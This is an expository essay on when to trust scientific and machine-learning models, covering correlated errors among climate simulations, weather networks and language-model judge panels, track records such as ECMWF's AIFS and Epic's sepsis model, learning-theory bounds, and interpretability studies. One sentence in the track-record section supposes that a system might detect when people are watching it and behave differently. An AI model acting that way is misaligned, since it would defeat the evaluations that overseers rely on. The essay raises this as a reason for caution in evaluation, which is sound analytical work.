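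In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg gave a more cautious version, in which agreement supports an if-then statement. One of his examples concerns a poison that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey $V$ and predators $P$ follow

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = gV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP,$$

where $g$ is the prey's growth rate, $m$ the predators' death rate, $a$ the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ the number of new predators that each catch supports. The two numbers rise and fall in cycles, with averages of $m/(ab)$ for the prey and $g/a$ for the predators. The poison lowers $g$ and raises $m$. If $g$ falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and $m$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, predators become 20% rarer and the pest 40% more common.

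A model that also limits the prey's food predicts different numbers but the same directions of change. The robust result is that if predators keep a pest in check, a poison that kills both tends to favour the pest. Someone still has to observe whether predators keep the pest in check in a particular orchard.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not an observation, and that a result shared by several false models may also be false. Defenders of robustness reasoning sometimes compare models to witnesses, whose matching stories are convincing if they had no chance to confer. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replies that models cannot have the kind of probabilistic independence this argument depends on. This is persuasive for most groups of simulations, because their builders learned from the same textbooks, simplified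 the same equations and sometimes copied one another's code.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement between models would make a prediction probably true, or at least justify much more confidence in it. She concluded that the climate models of the time did not meet them. Corey Dethier describes her conclusion as the apparent consensus among philosophers, but thinks the problem lies in relying on agreement, and that scientists can learn more from the same models in other ways. Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic about models that reproduce past warming, provided that they all include the same cause of it, such as greenhouse gases, and that scientists have separate evidence for each model's other assumptions.

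### What ten models are worth

Suppose $n$ models forecast a temperature, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The average forecast then has an error whose variance combines $n$ single terms and $n(n-1)$ terms for pairs:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Averaging ten models with independent errors leaves 10% of the single-model variance. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$, averaging ten models leaves 55%, and averaging a million still leaves about 50%. Ten such models reduce the variance only as much as $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ independent ones would, and no number of them can reduce it more than $1/r = 2$ independent ones would.

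Correlated errors also make the models look more reliable than they are. Suppose the typical error is 2 °C. Ten forecasts with independent errors will have a spread of about 2 °C, and their average will typically be wrong by 0.6 °C. With $r = 0.9$, the spread shrinks to about 0.6 °C and the typical error of the average grows to 1.9 °C. A forecaster who sees ten nearly identical forecasts needs to know whether their errors are correlated, and she cannot work that out from the forecasts alone.

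The effect of correlated errors on a majority vote depends on what the models share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if some circumstances make most voters wrong together, majority voting has an error rate that adding more voters cannot remove. For example, each model might be right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 30% of the time on the one question in ten that contains a trap. One model then scores 84%. A very large panel scores 90%, because it gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap wrong. If each model were right 60% of the time on the traps, a large enough panel would get almost everything right, even though the models' errors would still be correlated.

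### What differs between two networks

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" in another sense, which Grote and colleagues explain as the stability of one model's performance when conditions change. Durán and Formanek include robustness analysis in their list of sources of reliability. When people apply that list to networks, robustness analysis therefore becomes a different test, which a network can pass without agreeing with any other model.

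Developers who want several networks to compare can vary the random starting weights, the design or the training data. Varying the starting weights is easiest because they only have to change the seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. Since a seed is not an assumption about the atmosphere, agreement between networks with different seeds shows only that the result doesn't depend on luck in training. Developers learn more by varying the design, but networks with different designs can still share errors caused by gaps in their training data. Such gaps probably explain why both Pangu-Weather and Aurora failed the butterfly test.

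Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When two networks forecast different temperatures for the same place and time, we know that at least one is wrong before the temperature is observed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used such disagreement to expose a weakness in held-out tests. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The test cannot distinguish between these models, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developers get and how it will behave in new conditions.

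Their simplest example is the epidemic model described earlier. In the first weeks almost everybody is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$, and the case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The values $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ fit early growth of 0.3 per day, but so do $\beta = 0.35$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. About 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 58% with the second. Doctors can find out which pair is right by measuring $\gamma$, but there is no such measurement for a network's weights.

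D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the altered ones. Similarly, the performance of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was new to them than on the standard test.

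The same experiment shows that agreement can be weak evidence that a label is right. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. They agreed on the other 49% of the ObjectNet images, but the average copy was right on only 26% of all the ObjectNet images. Two copies must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images, which is nearly half of those they agreed on.

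### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and accept the majority's verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators were not independent either, but by the same measure they were equivalent to 5.8.

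Two other papers found similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two responses was better, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
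| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the table came from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were much less correlated between leading models and small ones, at 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models made many more errors.

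A panel may still be the sensible choice. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the best member was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a developer would have needed the right answers for some sentences to know which judge to pick.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more on errors, and so did more accurate models,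 even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer count as making the same error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges otherwise err independently on 5% of questions. Their recorded errors will then correlate at about 0.33. For judges that err on 35% of questions, the same faulty labels produce a correlation of only 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the labels barely affected their estimate for the ten small-model judges, but this gives little reassurance about the leading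 judges. In multiple-choice tests, models may also favour the same answer letter when they guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a pattern across 24 models, though it depended on one small model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But if two forecasters both give a 70% chance to every event in a set, and 70% of the events happen, their errors are perfectly correlated although neither has made a mistake. So the correlation makes it clear that the models give similar forecasts, without showing whether those forecasts are bad.

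Shared training is still a likely cause of much of the rest. Companies train their models on much the same public text and refine them by similar methods. Question difficulty explains little of the correlation in Kohli's or Hossain's results. Experiments have not yet shown which part of training is responsible. Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models to prefer the better of two responses, as companies commonly do. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this step alone probably does not explain why the leading models err together.

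### Networks and physics-based models

A learned weather model and a simulation differ in more than a random seed or a design. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested whether their errors differ too. The study combined temperature forecasts for British weather stations from MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's detailed physics-based model, and AIFS-CRPS, a network from ECMWF. At each forecast range, the better model got 80% of the weight and the other got 20%. The network was worse than MOGREPS-UK up to four days ahead, but the blend beat both at every range.

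A worse model can improve a forecast if its errors are different enough. Suppose the two models have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2 °C. With these weights and a correlation of 0.5, the blend's typical error is

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 \times 1.0^2 + 0.2^2 \times 1.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 1.2} \approx 0.94\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the blend's error is 1.02 °C, slightly worse than that of the better model alone. An improvement from blending is therefore evidence that the models do not simply repeat each other's errors.

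Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also blended AIFS-CRPS with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system. This blend performed worse than a blend of either model with MOGREPS-UK. Part of the reason may be that MOGREPS-UK, with its 2 km grid, forecasts local temperatures better than the other two. But the team also measured how much the models in each blend differed, and found little diversity between IFS and AIFS-CRPS. This is to be expected, because AIFS-CRPS was trained on reanalyses and other estimates of the atmosphere that ECMWF had produced with IFS.

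Agreement between a network and a physics-based model is better evidence when the model comes from a centre that did not produce the network's training data. Training a network directly on measurements, as ECMWF researchers have done with the experimental system GraphDOP, avoids inheriting the physics of another model, though a faulty satellite could still cause errors in both kinds of model. Similarly, two networks trained at different hospitals, on different patients and scanners, are better checks on each other than two copies trained at one hospital, but both may still reproduce habits common to the doctors who labelled the scans.

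Forecasters can estimate these correlations only from cases they have already checked, and the correlations may be higher in unusual weather. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all tended to underestimate record heat, so agreement among such networks that Friday will stay below the record is weak evidence that it will. If a physics-based model forecasts a record for the same day, the forecaster has a reason to look more closely, though physics-based models also raise false alarms.

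## Past success and changed conditions

If a network forecasts 39 °C for Friday and a simulation forecasts 42 °C, a forecaster will probably ask which has been right more often. People trust thermometers and doctors because of such records, usually without knowing how they reach their results. But past success supports a conclusion about a new case only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever affects success. People often leave that premise unstated, and the record alone cannot establish it.

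A bridge that has carried cars for fifty years will probably carry another one, whatever its colour, but its record is little help to someone who wants to drive a tank across. We can tell these cases apart because we know that a vehicle's weight, not its colour, affects whether the bridge will hold. Users of an opaque model often don't know which changes in conditions affect its reliability. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that a process need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances around the case at hand. This seems right, since a model for forecasting British weather doesn't have to work on Mars, but somebody still has to decide which circumstances are close enough.

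### What a clean record proves

A record without failures puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail, as with the 3,000 random test cases discussed earlier. If a model makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%.

Now suppose that 10% of the cases the model will meet in use are unlike any in the trials. The trials give no information about those cases, so the tester has to allow for the possibility that the model fails on all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes

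$$0.9 \times 0.3\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10.3\%.$$

A million trials on familiar cases without a failure would lower the bound only to 10.0%. But if theory or controlled experiments gave the tester good reason to think that the model fails on at most a fifth of the unfamiliar cases, the bound would fall to about 2.3%.

The trials must also be independent. A thousand forecasts from one summer may contain only fifty or so separate weather patterns. Fifty trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 6%, not the 0.3% that a thousand independent trials would give.

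### What learning theory promises

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on known data will carry over to new data. Its simplest guarantee concerns a finished model. If a tester draws $N$ cases at random from the distribution in which people will use the model, the probability that its success rate on them differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

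$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the probability of an error of more than 2 percentage points is below 0.1%.

The guarantee weakens when developers use the same cases to choose between models, because the best score among many is partly due to luck. With $K$ candidates, the bound is $K$ times as large. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases it is 67%, which guarantees very little, but increasing the number of cases to 18,000 lowers it to about 0.1%. Grote and colleagues therefore warn that developers can use a test set only once. A developer who sees the score, adjusts the network and tests it again on the same cases is also choosing between candidates.

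Training also selects one candidate from a set, and the set is far larger. A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. By the same formula, its developer would need about 28 billion training cases for the score on those cases to be reliable to within 2 points. Learning theorists have finer ways to measure how rich a set of candidates is, but Grote and colleagues write that deep learning often searches sets too rich for the theory to offer any interesting guarantee. A deep network can fit pure noise and then fail on new data. Developers must therefore rely on held-out tests, which assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

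The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a town has five kinds of morning, and each kind is either always followed by a wet afternoon or always followed by a dry one. A forecaster has seen three of the five. The other two could both lead to wet afternoons, both to dry ones, or to one of each in either order, which makes four possible cases. Whatever the forecaster predicts for these two, she gets both right in one case, only one right in two cases, and neither right in the fourth. Averaged over the four cases, every method gets half the unseen kinds right, including a method that always bets against the pattern so far. David Wolpert (1996) proved general results of this kind in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

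The average gives equal weight to every possible world, including the great majority in which the past has no bearing on the future. Few people believe that we live in such a world, but ruling that out is an assumption about the world, and the theorems imply that every learning method needs one.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2021) reply to the sceptical reading. They argue that the theorems treat learning methods as making predictions from data alone, whereas many standard methods also need the user to supply a model class, a set of candidate functions. A method that picks the best-fitting candidate can then be justified relative to that class. If the class is not too rich and the data are plentiful, the method will probably find a candidate nearly as good as the best one in the class, whichever distribution the data come from.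 This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the best candidate in a badly chosen class may be useless.

They defend the method but leave the user to defend the class of models. For a simulation, theory supplies much of that defence. A modeller who fits two coefficients in the equations of an epidemic has independent reasons to think that some pair of values will describe the outbreak fairly well. By contrast, the class of models that a large network can represent is so rich that it almost certainly contains a good forecaster, but that richness also means the theory offers little assurance that training will find it.

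### Techniques with a history

Modellers often simulate things they have no track record of simulating, such as the explosion of a particular star. Winsberg, following Hacking, holds that the techniques used to build a simulation can have a track record even when the simulation itself has none. John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer published one such technique, artificial viscosity, in 1950, and modellers have since applied it to a wide range of flows with shock waves. Someone who uses it in a new simulation can appeal to those decades of results.

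A technique's track record includes its failures. Durán and Formanek quote Winsberg's remark that techniques carry "their own history of prior (un)successes and accomplishments". Knowing where a technique has failed helps a modeller judge where to use it. Durán and Formanek also warn against moving a method that has worked in one field to a completely different one.

Weather forecasting has an unusually well-documented history of past success. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) includes results for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts going back to 1981. The share of ECMWF's ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over the past twenty years. ECMWF revised the program many times in those years, so the record reflects a way of building and correcting programs more than the quality of any one program.

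Higgs points out that learned weather models are too new to have a comparable record. Some of the techniques behind them are older. Researchers were training networks by making small adjustments to the weights in the 1980s, and have since done so successfully in many fields. But it is hard to tell what that success justifies expecting of a particular network.

### What survives retraining

Durán and Formanek adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. The example depends on having the same machine tomorrow, but retraining a network may change every weight in it.

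The most direct record of past success is that of a single trained network with fixed weights. Strictly speaking, that record ends when the weights change, which users may not notice. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. A company that had tested the March version on such questions would have learned little about the June version.

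A network's architecture stays the same when the network is retrained, but the architecture's past success is too general to be much use in judging a particular network. Transformers have succeeded with language, images and proteins, which shows that networks of this type can learn many things, but plenty of bad networks are also transformers.

The closest counterpart to one of Winsberg's techniques is the whole training recipe, which includes the architecture, data, loss and training schedule. Developers can repeat a recipe, and if it has produced good networks ten times, the eleventh will probably do about as well on a similar held-out test. But the fifty networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained from one recipe gave different results on altered photographs, so a recipe's record is better evidence about familiar cases than about new ones. Users may also trust a developer who has caught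 and corrected earlier mistakes, but then they are relying on people and their procedures.

Revisions to simulations can also bring surprises. In November 2024 ECMWF introduced an upgrade that improved most scores for its physics-based forecasts. Haiden and colleagues report that some individual forecasts in the ensemble were rather extreme afterwards. ECMWF traced this to the larger spread that the upgrade had introduced, and planned to reduce it. The modellers could link the side effect to a deliberate change and leave the rest of the program alone. Retraining a network gives developers no list of deliberate changes to check, so they have to test the new network more or less from the beginning.

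### A learned forecast in daily use

ECMWF made its own learned model, AIFS, fully operational on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It routinely scores both alongside its physics-based system, IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned forecasts had smaller errors for most quantities, typically by 5% to 15% a few days ahead. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues put the lead at about a third of a day, so an 80-hour learned forecast was roughly as good as a 72-hour physics-based one.

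This is much stronger evidence than a single held-out test, because the developers could not have seen the answers. It applies to only some quantities. AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than IFS did, but it generally predicted their intensity less well because it made them too weak. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who began using AI models in June 2025, combine several models and decide which to rely on for a given storm. One of the center's managers told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

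The record also showed some early signs of decline. Haiden and colleagues observed that the lead of learned models tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data. One likely reason is that the physics-based model keeps improving while a network with fixed weights does not. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee also noted a small decrease over twelve months in the skill of AIFS and several similar networks. Improvements to the physics-based model would not explain that decrease, but an unusually difficult year could, as could gradual changes in the data that the networks start from.

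A clearer test came in 2026, when ECMWF prepared an upgrade of IFS with a better representation of sea ice and a stronger link between ocean and atmosphere. AIFS starts every forecast from the estimate of current weather that IFS produces, so the upgrade changed its inputs. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, in tests with the new estimates, the first version of AIFS had errors up to 20% larger in temperature near the ground. The atmosphere had not changed, and ECMWF considered the new estimates more realistic. If asked how future cases might differ from past ones, a meteorologist would have mentioned record heat or warmer seas, but perhaps not more realistic estimates of current weather.

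*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF retrained the network using five months of trial data from the new system. When the final stage of training used only new data, the network either overfitted or failed to learn the new patterns properly. Mixing old and new data worked better. The resulting second version outperformed the first when both started from the new estimates. In the Arctic, however, its temperature errors were still up to 30% larger than those of the first version running on the old estimates. Part of that gap may come from how the errors were measured, since each version was compared with its own system's estimate of the truth. Chantry and colleagues found the decline less evident in comparisons with observations.

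ECMWF switched to the new versions of both systems on 12 May 2026. It also stopped running GraphCast, Aurora and other outside networks in real time. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) attributes this decision to the effects of the upgrade.

ECMWF dealt with the problem before it reached users, but it had unusual advantages. It was making the change itself, knew the date in advance and could run the old and new systems side by side. A hospital whose laboratory replaces an instrument may not realise that the change could affect a neural network that uses the results.

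### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine provides an older example of a track record that did not carry over. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to develop a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although researchers had published little independent evidence about it.

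In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a standard measure, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

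Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which the company said users should do before relying on it. If so, the earlier results supported only the locally tuned model, and a hospital that skipped the tuning could not rely on them. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's own patients, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics.

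The last change addressed a serious weakness: a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model that uses the order can score well by repeating that suspicion. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions that the original model made before doctors had apparently recognised the illness. On those predictions, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its good scores had come largely from predictions made after that point, when a warning is least useful.

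The number of hospitals using the model was not evidence of its accuracy, which supports the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's caution about trusting a technique because people use it. Grote and colleagues make a related objection to Durán and Formanek's list of sources of reliability, which includes a history of success and expert judgement. They argue that these two are good evidence only where a field has settled ways of using and checking a tool, and that learned models often arrive before such practices exist or disrupt them. Weather centres were already exchanging scores under agreed international rules when the first learned forecasts appeared, so there was a system in place for evaluating AIFS.

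### Outcomes that come late or never

Weather forecasts don't change the weather, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. But a sepsis alert may change the outcome it predicts by prompting early treatment. Suppose a good model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that treatment prevents half of those cases. The hospital's records will show 20 cases among the 100, so the model will seem to have been right only half as often as it was. To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital would ideally show doctors the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients, withhold them for the rest, and compare the two groups' outcomes.

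Sometimes nobody observes the outcome. A bank that uses a network to approve loans finds out which borrowers default, but never which rejected applicants would have repaid. Its record therefore contains no information about one of the two kinds of mistake, however long the record becomes.

For decades, simulations of future climate also could not be checked against the outcomes they predicted. When Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface, they relied on the physics of radiation and on laboratory measurements of how gases absorb it. Durán and Formanek observe that expert knowledge is more prominent than validation in climate science because data are scarce.

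Climate models did eventually build up a track record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what followed. Some of the others were wrong because their builders misjudged future emissions. After the researchers corrected for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent. They could make this correction because the physics in the models was separate from the guesses about emissions. When the sepsis model did badly in Michigan, no comparable calculation could show how much of the failure was due to different patients and how much to what the model had learned.

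When the outcomes that a learned model predicts won't be known until much later, its users can look for a substitute, such as an earlier outcome or a blind contest on cases that only the organisers know. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a 25-year mortgage can count missed payments in the first year. It then has to argue that the borrowers who pay on time that year are the ones who will still be paying after a recession, which the first year's data cannot show. Even a long record of good conduct may not be representative if the system might detect when people are watching it.

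## Looking inside the model: interpretability as a stand-in for theory

When climate modellers had no outcomes to check their projections against, they could rely on the physics they had built into their simulations. GraphCast's developers built in very little physics, but researchers may be able to examine the trained network and work out how it computes its forecasts. This is called mechanistic interpretability. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish it from functional interpretation, which relates a model's outputs to its inputs without following the operations in between.

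If an account of a network's mechanism is to replace theory as a ground for trust, it should do what theory does for the users of a simulation. Theory lets them predict what the program will do with untried inputs, helps them trace the cause of a wrong result, and indicates where the model will stop being valid. For example, many weather models assume that air pressure balances the weight of the air above. This assumption ignores vertical acceleration, so meteorologists can expect it to fail inside a violent thunderstorm before they have seen it fail.

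### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success so far concerns a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but still failed on the others. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

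By then it was adding by rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, adding $b$ to $a$ means starting at $a$ and turning through the angle for $b$. A sum above 112 wraps around past the top of the circle, so the turn ends at the remainder after division by 113.

The network first converts each number into a sine and a cosine, using an angle $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Its middle part then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

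$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. With $k = 1$, however, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, would score 1 and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network separates them by adding the scores for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

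Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

For this network, the account does nearly everything a theory would. It also showed that the rotation mechanism had been growing, undetected by test scores, for thousands of passes before accuracy on the other pairs improved. But a computer can check all 12,769 pairs in a moment, so nobody needs the account to trust the network. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization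 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images of the answers.

### Separating mixed signals

In larger networks, a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder.

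MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to GraphCast, which stores 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe at each of its 16 internal layers. They trained an autoencoder to rebuild the list of numbers $v$ at a point as a weighted sum:

$$v \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \alpha_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, called a feature, and $\alpha_j$ is the strength of that feature at the point. The autoencoder can use only 32 of the 4,096 features at each point, so it has to find patterns that recur. The researchers then compare where a feature is active with maps of known weather.

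One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones, in all the major ocean basins. As a cyclone detector it scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false detections, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the strength of this feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021). The storm strengthened when they increased the feature and weakened when they reduced it, while its path stayed roughly the same. After moderate changes, the storm's wind and pressure still obeyed the balance law that Sun and colleagues found FourCastNet's storms to violate. Increasing the feature by 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

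This is good evidence that the feature affects how strong a storm GraphCast forecasts. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast has a physically sound concept of a hurricane because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the later layers may have repaired a disturbed state. Another feature followed the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette showed only a correlation, and any feature that follows the northern seasons would correlate with sea ice. A better test would be whether the feature departs from its usual seasonal pattern when there is unusually little ice for the time of year.

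The researchers also trained autoencoders on a copy of GraphCast with random weights and again found features with daily and yearly rhythms. Those rhythms can therefore come from the weather data even if GraphCast has learned nothing. Other features in the trained model followed the layout of its internal grid instead of the weather.

Biologists have used the same method on networks trained on protein sequences. In 2025, for example, Elana Simon and James Zou reported finding features that correspond to binding sites and other known parts of proteins. Researchers have not yet applied mechanistic interpretability extensively to weather models, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026).

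### Tracing the steps in a language model

A list of features does not show how a network gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic to show these steps for a single prompt. They first build a replacement model, in which features do the work of the units that are hard to interpret. They then draw an arrow from each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ that it affects, with a strength of

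$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. In one example, the model completes the abbreviation for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after somebody has supplied the N. The graph contains three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for that word's first letter, and from there to the output "DAG".

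The main doubt is whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original. In tests on a small language model, the two chose the same next word or word fragment for 50% of prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. When they study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the mechanisms may still differ. To test this, they alter features in the original model. The effects generally follow the arrows in the graph. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one word to another. On a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

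*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method calculates which pattern, added to the model's internal activity, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. The paper calls the part of the activity made up of these patterns the "J-space", after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation.

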